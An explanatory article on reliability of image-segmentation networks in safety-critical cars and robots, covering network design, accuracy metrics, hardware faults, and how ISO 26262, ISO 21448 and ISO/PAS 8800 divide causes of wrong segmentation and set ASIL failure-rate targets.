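# Reliability requirements for image segmentation in safety-critical vehicles and robots

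## Image segmentation on embedded hardware

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, person, car or sky, to every pixel of an image. A segmentation network does this for each camera image and outputs the labels as a segmentation map. Driver-assistance and self-driving software uses these maps to work out where a car can go, and mobile robots use them to choose the ground they travel over. The network usually runs on an embedded computer, which is built into the machine and has fixed limits on power and memory and little time to process each image.

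A segmentation map can be wrong because of a hardware fault while the network is running, or because the network itself makes a mistake on working hardware, as when it labels a grey coat as asphalt.

### From the camera to the brakes

*Create Occupancy Grid Using Monocular Camera and Semantic Segmentation*, a tutorial from the software company MathWorks, follows a single frame through most of the chain. The network scores each pixel for 11 classes and labels it with the highest-scoring class. The software then treats road pixels as free space and all other pixels as obstacles.

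At this point the result is still in image coordinates, where a metre of road near the bumper covers far more pixels than a metre in the distance. The software uses the camera's height and angle to project the road scores onto a view from above that reaches 20 metres ahead and 3 metres to each side. It divides this area into 25-centimetre cells and gives each cell a probability of being occupied, which is one minus the average road score at 400 sample points in the cell. The grid then becomes a costmap, which marks open and blocked areas for a path planner.

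In a car, control software turns the planned path into steering and braking commands. If a pedestrian stands in the lane and the network gives the pedestrian's pixels low road scores, the system marks the cells at that spot as occupied, the planner finds the lane blocked, and the car brakes. If the network gives those pixels high road scores, the system marks the cells as free, and later steps can't detect the pedestrian without another source of information, such as radar.

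A mobile robot can use the same kind of map differently, because it can often cross ground that is not road. Gonzalez, in *Navigating with Semantic Segmentation (Nvidia Jetson)*, a tutorial for the open-source navigation software Nav2, gives each class a travel cost: 0 for sidewalk, 127 for background and 254 for grass. The simulated robot then prefers the sidewalk. An engineer chooses these costs, and changing them changes the route. In the experiments of *Sem-NaVAE* (2026), a robot took shorter paths when the researchers lowered the cost of grass. *Towards Capability-Aware Traversability Navigation for Unstructured Environments* (2026) combines one terrain map with a separate list, for each robot, of how well it handles each kind of ground. Because robots differ in this way, a labeling error that is harmless to one can leave another stuck.

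### Inside the network

Most segmentation networks have an encoder, which extracts features from the image, and a decoder, which turns those features into a full-size segmentation map. In *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024) built such a network for driving scenes. It is a U-Net, a common encoder-decoder design first used to segment biomedical images.

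The network's basic operation is convolution. A filter, a small block of numbers called weights, slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, sums the products and adds another number, the bias. The results form a new image, called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Later filters work on stacks of feature maps, so a 3-by-3 filter over 32 maps has 288 weights and one bias. During training, a program gradually adjusts the weights and biases until the network's output matches the labels people have given to example images.

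After each 3-by-3 convolution come two simpler steps. Batch normalisation rescales a value z to

γ · (z − μ) / √v + β

where μ and v are the mean and variance of such values in the training data, and γ and β are two more numbers that training sets. The activation function ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces any negative result with zero. If z is 7, μ is 5, v is 4, γ is 1.5 and β is −2, batch normalisation gives −0.5 and ReLU turns that into 0. Without a step of this kind, a stack of convolutions would amount to one single convolution, and extra layers would add nothing.

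The encoder has five levels. Between levels, the network keeps only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block, which halves the width and height of the feature maps. Values deep in the encoder summarise large parts of the scene, which helps to distinguish a road from a grey wall, but they no longer hold the exact position of an edge. The decoder enlarges the maps again, and skip connections restore the lost detail by copying feature maps from the encoder to the decoder level of the same size. A last layer computes one score per class for each pixel. The network has 31.14 million parameters, the values learned during training, and performs 34.6 billion arithmetic operations per image.

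### Measuring overlap

The usual measure of a segmentation map is intersection over union (IoU). For one class, it is the number of pixels that belong to the class both in truth and in the network's output, divided by the number that belong to it in at least one of the two. Take a made-up image of 16 pixels, with R for road and P for person:

```
Truth        Network
R R R R      R R R R
R P P R      R R P P
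R P P R      R R P P
R R R R      R R R R
```

The network has placed the person one pixel too far to the right. Two pixels are labeled person in both grids and six are labeled person in at least one, so the IoU for person is 2/6, or 0.33. For road it is 10/14, or 0.71. The mean over the two classes, mIoU, is 0.52.

Pixel accuracy, the share of pixels with the right label, is 12/16 or 75% here. If we add correctly labelled road around the same scene until the image has 1,000 pixels, accuracy rises to 99.6% while the IoU for person stays at 0.33. The effect also appears in real data. Rassekh (2026), in *Backbone Matters*, trained 52 encoder-decoder networks on driving scenes, and most labelled 78 to 86% of pixels correctly with an mIoU of only about 32 to 44%. The best mIoU was 62.6%.

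mIoU gives every class the same weight, so a rare class counts as much as a common one, though it takes no account of how dangerous a mistake is. The average can also hide a very weak class. *Robust 2D Traversability Mapping for Construction AMRs* (2026) describes a building-site robot whose network reached an IoU of 0.953 for sky and 0.816 for flat road, but 0.188 for wet mud, which was rare in the training data and is the class most likely to trap a wheel.

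### What embedding changes

The network in the MathWorks tutorial takes about a second per frame. A car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres in that time. More hardware would shorten that time, but a vehicle has to carry, power and cool it. *MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic et al., 2025) reports that chips for cars have peak speeds of 5 trillion to 1,000 trillion operations per second and draw tens to hundreds of watts.

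Designers choose among several kinds of processor. A graphics processor (GPU) performs thousands of multiplications in parallel and is easy to reprogram. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture, so they can implement the network directly as a circuit. A neural accelerator is a processor, or part of one, designed almost solely for the multiplications and additions in neural networks.

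The choice of hardware depends on power use and variation in response time as well as average speed. Khadem Hosseini and Mirzakuchaki (2025), in *Real-Time Semantic Segmentation on FPGA for Autonomous Vehicles Using LMIINet*, object that GPUs use a lot of power and that their response time varies with scheduling and memory traffic, which is a problem for a control unit with a hard deadline. They are arguing for their own FPGA design, but segmentation on FPGAs does work. Ghielmetti, Loncar and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time semantic segmentation on FPGAs for autonomous vehicles with hls4ml*, achieved a response time of 4.9 milliseconds per image using less than 30% of one FPGA board's resources, although they had to shrink an already small network to do it.

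Shrinking a network usually starts with the number format. Training normally uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which can represent values up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸, although most weights lie close to zero. Quantisation replaces these numbers with coarser ones, typically 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values, together with a scale factor. With a scale of 0.01, the integers −128 to 127 represent weights from −1.28 to 1.27, and a weight of 0.537 is stored as 54, which represents 0.54. The 8-bit weights take a quarter of the memory, and integer arithmetic generally takes less time and energy.

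Pruning removes the parameters that matter least. It can set individual weights to zero, which saves time only if the processor can skip zeros, or it can delete whole filters. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues deleted filters and then quantised the pruned network. The last column is the unweighted average of the IoUs they report for five classes.

| Version of the U-Net | Parameters (millions) | Operations per image (billions) | Size (MB) | Mean IoU (%) |
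|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 32-bit | 31.14 | 34.60 | 118.77 | 90.2 |
| Pruned, 32-bit | 0.31 | 8.49 | 1.24 | 90.1 |
| Original, 8-bit | 31.14 | 34.60 | 29.70 | 89.8 |
| Pruned, 8-bit | 0.31 | 8.49 | 0.31 | 89.9 |

The smallest version uses nearly 400 times less memory than the original and loses about a third of a point of IoU. These figures are for fault-free hardware, and both techniques also change how the network responds to a flipped bit.

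A lighter network can also run faster. The open-source driving project Autoware gave its SceneSeg network a lighter decoder and 8-bit arithmetic. The Autoware Foundation's *Introducing Lite Models* reports that the network's speed on a small Nvidia computer rose from 10.2 to 87.6 frames per second. At 50 km/h, a car would then travel 16 centimetres between frames instead of 1.4 metres.

### Networks and benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

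Convolutional encoder-decoders like the U-Net remain common. Transformers such as SegFormer are also used; they relate distant parts of an image directly but usually need more computation. Some robots use open-vocabulary models, which take class names as text, so an engineer can add a class such as "sand" without retraining. The Nav2 documentation now includes a tutorial for SAM3, a large general-purpose segmentation model. Other networks label a view from above instead of the camera image; *CycleBEV* (2026) describes the main ways of learning that projection from data. Shojaei and colleagues also see carmakers moving towards end-to-end models, which go from sensor data to driving decisions in one system and need not produce a segmentation map.

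Shojaei and colleagues built MLPerf Automotive, the first standard public benchmark for machine learning on automotive computers. The industry consortium MLCommons runs it together with a consortium for vehicle computing. Its segmentation test runs DeepLabv3+, a convolutional encoder-decoder, on synthetic street scenes of 3840 by 2160 pixels and reports the response time that 99.9% of frames meet. That percentage is strict for such benchmarks, but it still allows one frame in a thousand to take longer. In a test mode that runs at 15 frames per second, this is one late frame every 67 seconds, with no limit on how late it may be.

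MLCommons' *MLPerf Automotive* benchmark lets chip makers use lower-precision numbers as long as the network keeps 99.9% of the accuracy it has in 32-bit floating point. This is a sensible way to compare chips, since it limits how much accuracy anyone can give up for speed. But a chip can still pass if it repeats the reference network's mistakes, such as overlooking a child at the kerb. The first round, version 0.5, took place in July 2025 and was still the latest on the results page in mid-2026. It drew nine entries from two organisations. Three were for segmentation, and none were in the category for hardware that meets functional-safety requirements. Shojaei and colleagues plan to add accuracy measures more relevant to safety, such as accuracy on rare and difficult objects. The benchmark tests speed and accuracy only on working hardware, so it doesn't show what happens when a component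 fails.

### Fault, error and failure

The standard vocabulary for that question comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure occurs when the service a system delivers to its user departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or presumed cause of an error.

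Suppose a neutron from cosmic radiation disturbs a memory cell in the car's computer (the fault). The cell holds one bit of a weight in the network's last layer that contributes to the score for road. The strike flips the highest bit of the exponent, changing the weight from 0.5 to about 1.7 × 10³⁸ (the error). In the next frame, the network multiplies this weight by the values of a feature map, and wherever those values are above zero, road gets the highest score. The network labels the pixels on a pedestrian as road, the costmap shows a free lane, and the car does not brake (the failure).

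The chain can stop at any step. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach the system's output. If the neutron had hit the lowest bit of the same weight, the value would have changed by less than a ten-millionth, and the segmentation map would almost certainly have stayed the same.

Whether a wrong segmentation map is a failure or a fault depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. It is a failure for an engineer responsible only for the network, but an external fault for the engineer responsible for the planner. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* therefore describes a chain in which the failure of one part causes a fault in the next.

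The neutron strike is a transient fault because it ends at once and the cell still works. A permanent fault, such as a broken transistor that holds one bit of a multiplier at 1, remains even after data is reloaded. It stays dormant while the correct value of that bit is 1 and becomes active at the first calculation that needs a 0. A transient fault can still have lasting effects. A flipped bit in a feature map disappears when the next frame overwrites it, but a flipped bit in a stored weight corrupts frame after frame until the weight is reloaded.

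The network's mislabelling of the grey coat as asphalt fits this scheme less easily, because the output is wrong even though every transistor works and every weight has the value set in training.

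## Which standard covers which cause of a wrong segmentation

The cause of a wrong segmentation determines which standard applies and what the manufacturer should have done beforehand. For example, three cars of different makes may produce segmentation maps that look the same, with a pedestrian's grey coat labelled as road, for different reasons. In the first car, radiation has flipped a bit in a stored weight. In the second, the tool that converted the network to 8-bit integers wrote a scale factor of 0.1 instead of 0.01, making one layer's weights ten times too large. In the third, the hardware is sound and the software runs as the developers intended, but the training images contained few grey coats against wet asphalt, and the network never learned to separate the two.

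### Three causes of a wrong map

The flipped bit is a random hardware fault. It is a physical fault that occurs at an unpredictable time and affects one car but not the next one off the production line. Engineers can't predict which car it will affect, but they can estimate how often such faults occur across a fleet, so they manage them with failure rates.

The wrong scale factor is a systematic fault. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) takes its definition of a systematic failure from IEC 61508, the general standard for the safety of electronic control systems. Such a failure is deterministically linked to a cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or something similar can eliminate it. Every car that received the faulty file has the same oversized weights, and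 a new computer with the same file makes the same mistake. A failure rate means little here, because the error is either in the file or it isn't. Engineers rely instead on reviews, tests and a disciplined development process.

The network that cannot tell coats from asphalt has a performance insufficiency, meaning that the function as designed is not good enough for that street in that weather. Like a systematic fault, it affects every car and recurs under the same conditions. But the wrong scale factor departed from the design, which called for 0.01, whereas the network's weights and code all match the design.

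An engineer can roughly tell the causes apart by replaying the recorded frame on an identical, healthy computer with a fresh copy of the software. If the error disappears, the fault was in the car's computer. If it comes back, the engineer checks the software against its specification. A mismatch means a systematic fault; otherwise, the cause is a performance insufficiency.

This test fails in two situations. If the camera was damaged, the recording already contains the damage, so any computer will reproduce the error. The test also fails without a specification to compare against, and neural networks mostly lack one because nobody writes down how to recognise a coat. According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, developers of machine-learning functions work less from specifications and more from data. Most disputes over the examples below come from this lack of a specification.

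### Malfunction and the limits of the function

ISO's *Road vehicles. Functional safety* (2018), known as ISO 26262, is the main functional-safety standard for production cars. It covers hazards that arise when a safety-related electrical or electronic system malfunctions because of a random hardware fault or a systematic fault. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver could control it. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, which sets how rigorous the later work must be.

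Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe ISO 26262 as fault-oriented. They also point out that it goes well beyond process guidance by requiring evidence for individual pieces of software, such as written safety requirements and tests of each unit. The standard's scope statement excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems, meaning how well they do their job when they work as designed. So in principle, a maker could satisfy ISO 26262 with a network that labels grey coats as road in every frame, as long as the computer runs the network correctly.

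ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this omission. It deals with the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) and addresses hazards from functional insufficiencies, including performance insufficiencies and gaps in the specification. An insufficiency usually stays hidden until a triggering condition exposes it. The car with too few grey coats in its training data may drive for months without trouble until a pedestrian in grey steps onto wet asphalt at dusk. ISO 21448 doesn't apply to faults that ISO 26262 covers, so in principle the two don't overlap.

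ISO 21448 applies only where safety depends on the vehicle's awareness of its surroundings and that awareness comes from sensors and algorithms. This includes emergency braking and all levels of driving automation, so the standard covers a segmentation network that helps to steer or brake a car.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

Neither of these standards was written specifically for machine learning. In December 2024, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, filled part of that gap. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which needs less agreement among national standards bodies than a full International Standard. It covers AI elements in production vehicles, including the trained model. Its scope names output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors as sources of unsafe behaviour, and these closely match the three causes of a wrong segmentation.

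| Cause | Grey-coat example | Vehicle standard | Term in ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random hardware fault | Flipped bit in a weight | ISO 26262 | Random hardware error |
| Systematic fault | Wrong scale factor | ISO 26262 | Systematic error |
| Performance insufficiency | Too few grey coats in training | ISO 21448 | Output insufficiency |

ISO/PAS 8800 adds to the older standards rather than replacing them. For malfunctions, it tailors or extends clauses of ISO 26262. Software testing is one area that needs such changes. ISO 26262 requires tests of each software unit, which works when a program's behaviour is determined by its code. A U-Net's code is short and repetitive, and its behaviour depends on 31 million weights. A unit test can show that the convolution routine multiplies and adds correctly, but not that the trained network labels a coat correctly. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore has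 an annex on the gaps between ISO 26262 and machine learning, and another on which parts of a neural network to treat as software units.

For functional insufficiencies, ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 21448. It adds a causal model of where an AI system's insufficiencies come from, which developers use to derive safety requirements and choose countermeasures. It also defines a separate life cycle for the training data, from requirements and design through verification to maintenance, with its own safety analysis. Under ISO 21448 alone, a team could test the finished function thoroughly without examining the images used to train it.

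ISO/PAS 8800 also covers some systems that ISO 21448 does not. ISO's example is an engine control unit that uses AI to improve its performance. ISO 21448 doesn't apply to this unit, which doesn't perceive the road.

ISO/PAS 8800 mainly gives principles for arguing, project by project, that the risk is acceptably low. ISO states in the introduction that AI applications are too varied, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on the process or the product. The document focuses on machine learning but leaves out the details of particular methods, and it gives deep neural networks, the kind used for segmentation, as an example of such a method. It also leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level standards. A team therefore needs a safety requirement from the analysis of the whole vehicle before it can apply ISO/PAS 8800, for example that the car must not drive into a pedestrian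 in its lane. The team then works out what the network must do to meet that requirement.

### The general standards behind them

IEC 61508 applies to electronic safety systems across industries, including those in factories, chemical plants and machines that move. ISO 26262 adapts it for road vehicles. Faults were originally divided into random hardware faults and systematic faults. According to TR 5469's history of this division, engineers concentrated on random failures when safety functions consisted only of hardware, and turned to mistakes in design and development as software took over more of the work.

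Machine learning errors are hard to fit into these two categories. ISO/IEC TR 5469 keeps both and adds that, for functions containing AI, developers must pay extra attention to whether the system's "systematic capabilities" are sufficient for the environment it will work in. This in effect treats a performance insufficiency as a question of systematic capability. For performance limits themselves, the report refers readers to ISO 21448, the car industry's separate standard on the subject.

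A delivery robot on a pavement is not a production road vehicle, so none of the three automotive documents applies to it. Its makers work from IEC 61508 and the robot standards described in a later section. Some of them will face an obstacle at the outset because, according to TR 5469, mature functional-safety standards do not deal with AI, and some forbid it.

TR 5469 also sorts AI technologies into classes by how well existing safety standards apply to them. ISO equates Class I with AI for which ISO 26262 is sufficient on its own. A small model whose inputs and outputs have a known physical relationship could belong in Class I, because engineers can check it against the physics. A segmentation network can hardly belong there, since no formula determines which pixels show a person.

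### A cracked lens and a camera that ages

The division between the standards looks clear as long as each error has one cause. Sensors are a good test of it because a camera ages, gets dirty and is exposed to the weather. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, November 2026) sorts the faults of cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, into five categories by root cause: hardware, environmental, calibration, software and synergistic, the last for combinations. The paper uses "fault" more broadly than ISO does, to include fog and glare.

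They then map hardware, calibration and software faults mainly to ISO 26262, and environmental ones to ISO 21448. They call this mapping indicative, and their examples show why.

If a stone cracks a camera lens, damp air can get in overnight, and in the morning the condensation along the crack can scatter the light of a low sun. Possenti and colleagues place this combination at the intersection of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, since the crack is a hardware fault and the condensation is an outside condition. Two competent teams could miss the problem because neither tests a cracked lens with condensation. The ISO 26262 team might estimate how often lenses crack and find that a hairline crack in a dry lens barely changes the image, while the ISO 21448 team might find that the network performs adequately with condensation on an intact lens. Possenti and colleagues warn that fault detectors designed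 for single faults may also miss such combinations.

ISO 26262 fits the whole event better than ISO 21448 does, because an undamaged camera would have kept the water out and a workshop can remove the cause by replacing a part. An expert could object that a stone chip is not an ordinary random hardware fault. Its frequency depends on the road surface and the distance to the car in front, so a handbook of failure rates for electronic parts is little help. Under either classification, the ISO 21448 tests have to include the crack, or the combination of crack and water stays untested.

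The taxonomy has the same problem with leaking seals. It lists a degraded seal that lets moisture into a lidar as a hardware fault, but salt and humidity that corrode any sensor's seals as an environmental one. The paper's mapping therefore assigns the first to ISO 26262 and the second to ISO 21448, although an engineer who opened the housings would find a leaking seal and a wet sensor in both cases. Sorting by root cause is sensible in research, where experimenters know the cause because they created it. After a failure on the road, engineers may need laboratory analysis to determine the cause and therefore which standard should have prevented the failure.

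The software uses the camera's angle to project the segmentation map onto a view from above, so the error in an obstacle's position depends on how far the camera has drifted out of calibration. On a flat road, a camera mounted 1.5 metres high sees the foot of an obstacle 20 metres away at about 4.3 degrees below the horizontal. If the camera has tilted up or down by one degree since calibration, the software places that obstacle at about 16 or 26 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt. If it places the obstacle too far away, the car may brake much too late even though every pixel of the segmentation map is correct.

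Possenti and colleagues assign calibration faults mainly to ISO 26262 but add that miscalibration due to ageing may fall under either standard. ISO 26262 defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause an element to fail, so the classification depends on how much drift counts as abnormal. If the specification allows half a degree, a drift of one degree is a malfunction and falls under ISO 26262. If the car misplaces obstacles dangerously at 0.4 degrees, every part is within its limits but the function itself is inadequate, so ISO 21448 applies. If nobody set a limit, experts can reasonably classify the omission as either a systematic design fault or an insufficiency of specification. It is useful to specify the limit early and monitor drift against it, because each sensor can appear to work normally while the sensors' measurements gradually become inconsistent with one another.

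### Damaged weights and wrong labels

The taxonomy stops where the sensor's data reach the neural network, so faults inside the network need separate treatment.

Model weights damaged in storage can cause a wrong segmentation. Flash memory holds each bit as an electric charge, which can leak away over the years and change a weight. This is a random hardware fault. ISO 26262 covers the memory chip, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the fault's effect on the trained model.

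The classification can be disputed once someone asks why the charge leaked. If the designers chose a chip unfit for the heat behind a windscreen, weights will decay in many cars after a few hot summers. Each failure looks random, but the fault is systematic because a design mistake caused it. If a software update cut the file short, the fault is systematic from the start. If an attacker changed the weights, separate cybersecurity standards apply. Examining one damaged car may not show which explanation is right, but comparing it with other cars of the same model often will.

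Mislabelled training images are harder to assign to a standard. If labellers trace pedestrians carelessly and leave the shins and feet marked as road, the network learns this error and labels people's feet as road in every car that uses it.

There is a good argument that mislabelled training data is a systematic fault under ISO 26262, because training is part of how the product is made, someone did it wrongly, and the remedy is to correct the labels and retrain. The opposing argument is that nothing in the car malfunctions. The computer correctly runs the network with the weights that training produced, and the result is poor performance, which ISO 26262 excludes.

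The number of wrong labels affects which view is more convincing. If a third of the images share the flaw, the labels clearly led to the error, which fits the definition of a systematic failure. If only one image in a thousand has it, the correct labels may outweigh the wrong ones during training, and a network trained on corrected images may still make the original mistake. If it does, nobody can show that the labels caused the mistake, and "performance insufficiency" is the more accurate term. A team that follows ISO/PAS 8800 has to analyse its dataset for safety in either case, so it should look for bad labels before deciding how to classify them. This requirement is probably the most useful thing the document adds for segmentation, where people label images pixel by pixel and can easily make small tracing errors.

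### The overturned lorry

ISO 21448 covers wrong segmentations that occur when the hardware works and the labels were right, but an unusual scene exposes a limit of the function. For example, suppose a lorry lies on its side across a motorway. In the camera image, it appears as a large pale rectangle with no wheels beneath it, and a network trained only on upright lorries gives much of it a high score for road. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the same event as an output insufficiency and directs attention to the dataset that lacked such scenes.

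Some engineers would still call it a fault when a network misses a lorry lying on its side. The lorry is a vehicle on the road, so if the network was required to recognise vehicles on the road, it has not met its specification. ISO/IEC TR 5469 lends this view some support because it describes a model as incorrect if its training data leave out important cases, and engineers describe defects in the same way.

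ISO 21448 fits mistakes caused by omissions from a dataset better than ISO 26262 does. No dataset contains everything that can lie on a motorway. If every omission were a systematic fault, every mistake by any network would be one too, and ISO 26262 would have to cover nominal performance, which it excludes. Its methods for avoiding design mistakes, such as reviews against a specification, would also be of little use, because a reviewer cannot identify everything missing from an endless list. Under ISO 21448, it can still be disputed whether the specification or the network's performance was insufficient. If the developers never thought of overturned vehicles, the specification was insufficient, and the remedy is better analysis of what can happen on a road. If they listed overturned vehicles and the network still fails, its performance was insufficient, and the remedy is better data or a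 better network.

More driving data will not necessarily help, because ordinary motorway footage contains thousands of upright lorries for each overturned one. TR 5469 warns that reinforcing a model with the cases people already observe can steer it away from rare but real ones. Adding such footage may therefore raise the network's average accuracy without improving how it segments overturned lorries, and may even make it worse at them.

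### Revisions under way in December 2026

On 16 March 2026, ISO abandoned *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, a preliminary project for a further specification on AI in vehicles. On 7 October, it registered two new projects, both for full International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will contain definitions and concepts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will contain general requirements and a life cycle for AI safety, which leaves room for later parts on particular methods such as machine learning. Registration comes near the start of the process, before any draft for a public vote. The 2024 specification is still in print, and ISO has marked it for revision.

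The 2024 document's scope statement lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors, but the new projects' scope statement lists only "AI errors". The drafters may mean this as shorthand for all three, or they may draw the categories differently, which would reopen the question of where mislabelled images belong. They will have to decide in Part 1.

On 2 June 2026, the working group responsible for the 2024 document also began two technical reports. One will apply ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases. The other, ISO's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, covers measurement, which the 2024 document discusses mostly in general terms.

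For other industries, ISO and IEC are developing TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a series of technical specifications with the same title as TR 5469. Unlike a technical report, which can only inform, a technical specification can set requirements. According to DIN, the German standards body, Part 1 will contain requirements for AI inside a safety function, for conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and for AI as a tool in developing safety functions. Developers are meant to use it with the functional-safety standards for their field. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 in May 2024. Part 3, a collection of examples, is a committee draft whose voting and comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

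The third edition of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, is further along. A twelve-week ballot on Part 5, which covers hardware, opened on 14 October 2026 and runs until early January 2027. A ballot on Part 10, which contains the guidelines, opened the same day. In January 2024, the certification company UL Solutions predicted publication in 2027 (*What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262*), which still looks possible if the vote goes well.

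The draft of Part 5 still excludes nominal performance, so the boundary with ISO 21448 does not change. It also exempts systems already in development when the new edition is published. A segmentation computer that a carmaker is designing now will therefore probably have to meet the 2018 edition, including its failure-rate targets for hardware.

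## Failure-rate targets and what they demand of the network

ISO 26262 sets failure-rate targets for dangerous events on the road, not for neural networks. A network inherits a target because the car relies on its output. Engineers therefore start with an event such as "the car does not brake for a pedestrian" and derive a target in failures per hour.

### Rating the missed pedestrian

The first step in ISO 26262 is hazard analysis and risk assessment, which determines the ASIL from ratings of severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, injuries that may well be fatal. Exposure runs from E0 to E4. E3 covers situations that take up 1 to 10% of operating time, and E4 covers those that take up more than 10%. Controllability runs from C0 to C3. At C1, at least 99% of drivers or other people involved could still avoid the harm; at C2, at least 90% could;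 at C3, fewer than 90% could.

A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an ASIL. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes adding the digits as a shortcut that works as long as no rating is zero. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality management (QM) is enough.

If a driverless car travelling at 50 km/h in town fails to detect a pedestrian, the failure is rated S3 because the impact can kill. It is rated E4 if people walk near or across the car's path for more than a tenth of its driving time. It is rated C3 because nobody in the car is watching and a pedestrian who expects it to stop has little time to jump clear. The ratings sum to 10, so the event is ASIL D. If the car has an attentive driver, and nine in ten such drivers would brake in time, controllability drops to C2 and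 the event is ASIL C.

The ratings are easy to add up, but they depend on judgement. If the team estimates that pedestrians are near the car's path for 9% of driving time instead of 11%, exposure falls to E3 and ASIL D becomes ASIL C, which allows ten times as many hardware failures. *SaSeVAL* (2021) gives the same ratings of S3, E3 and C3 for an automated car that fails to warn of road works and hand control back. Controllability is rated C3 because the driver is not supposed to be watching the road.

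Speed and pedestrian access can matter even more, and could determine whether the same perception software needs no ASIL or a demanding one. In *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System*, Pandey, Stevens and Liu (2026) rated collisions with pedestrians for driverless delivery vans in a depot, where fixed sensors monitor the floor and a central computer plans the vans' paths. They rated the safety goal that these sensors detect obstacles in a van's path as QM (no ASIL) below 10 mph in areas closed to pedestrians, ASIL A at 10 to 25 mph in the same areas, and ASIL C at 10 to 25 mph where people could walk freely.

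One of their ratings is hard to follow. They rate the loss of the van's own obstacle detector at high speed among pedestrians as only ASIL B, because they say the van's automatic emergency braking still provides some control. But that braking relies on a signal from the detector that has just failed. A better argument would be that the depot's sensors can still stop the van.

Experts don't always agree on ratings either. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) collects 3,000 cases from industrial projects, all about unintended drive force. Two functional-safety engineers reviewed each case independently and agreed on about 90% of the entries. They were checking the results of earlier workshops, so they would probably have agreed less if they had rated the cases from scratch. The best of nine language models of the GPT-5.5 generation got the ASIL right in 53% of test cases, and controllability was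 a main source of the models' errors.

The scales may not suit driverless cars. Johansson and Sanfridson argue that the number of relevant situations may be vast, and that the car's own decisions change the exposure. For example, a car that slows down near schools changes how often it meets the hazard and how severe the outcome can be. They propose setting a maximum frequency for each class of consequence instead.

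Within ISO 26262, ASIL D is a reasonable working assumption for a car that brakes and steers itself. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) assigns that level to the goal of avoiding wrong vehicle guidance, and *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) assigns it to an emergency-braking control unit. The latter paper also describes perception at ASIL B alongside braking and steering at ASIL D. Engineers can justify such a split if independent channels share the safety requirement, a method called ASIL decomposition that a later section covers.

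### What the ASIL demands of the hardware

Hazard analysis produces safety goals, such as braking for a pedestrian in the car's lane, and each goal has an ASIL. Engineers then use Part 5 of the standard to evaluate how well the hardware handles random faults. ISO (2018) applies Part 5 to programmable chips such as FPGAs as well as fixed ones.

The most direct measure is the rate at which such faults violate the safety goal. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (In Compliance Magazine, 2016) gives a limit of 10 FIT for ASIL D, or one violation in 100 million hours, and 100 FIT for ASIL C and B. These targets are required for D and C but only recommended for B. ASIL A has no target, although *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists it at about one failure per million hours in a comparison of industries.

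Two further measures are percentages. The single-point fault metric is the share of the safety-related failure rate that comes from faults that cannot violate the goal on their own, because they are harmless or a safety mechanism catches them. The latent-fault metric is the share of that portion that comes from faults that do not stay hidden until another fault makes them dangerous.

*In Compliance Magazine* gives the example of an electric power-steering system. The chip that drives the motor has a failure rate of 28 FIT for delivering too much current, a fault that could turn the wheel without the driver's command. A current check catches 90% of these failures and cuts the power through a relay. The other 10%, or 2.8 FIT, count directly against the safety goal. If the relay has already jammed without anyone noticing, the check can detect an overcurrent but can't stop it. The jammed relay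 is a latent fault, and the system looks for it by testing the relay at every start.

Infineon's *AURIX™ MCU*, a note from the chip maker, lists the percentages from the 2018 edition:

| ASIL | Safety-goal violations | Status of that target | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no target | none | no target | no target |
| B | under 100 FIT | recommended | at least 90% | at least 60% |
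| C | under 100 FIT | required | at least 97% | at least 80% |
| D | under 10 FIT | required | at least 99% | at least 90% |

The standard presents the table's values as a "possible source" for a project's own targets, and it allows engineers to evaluate each cause of a violation separately instead of adding up one overall rate.

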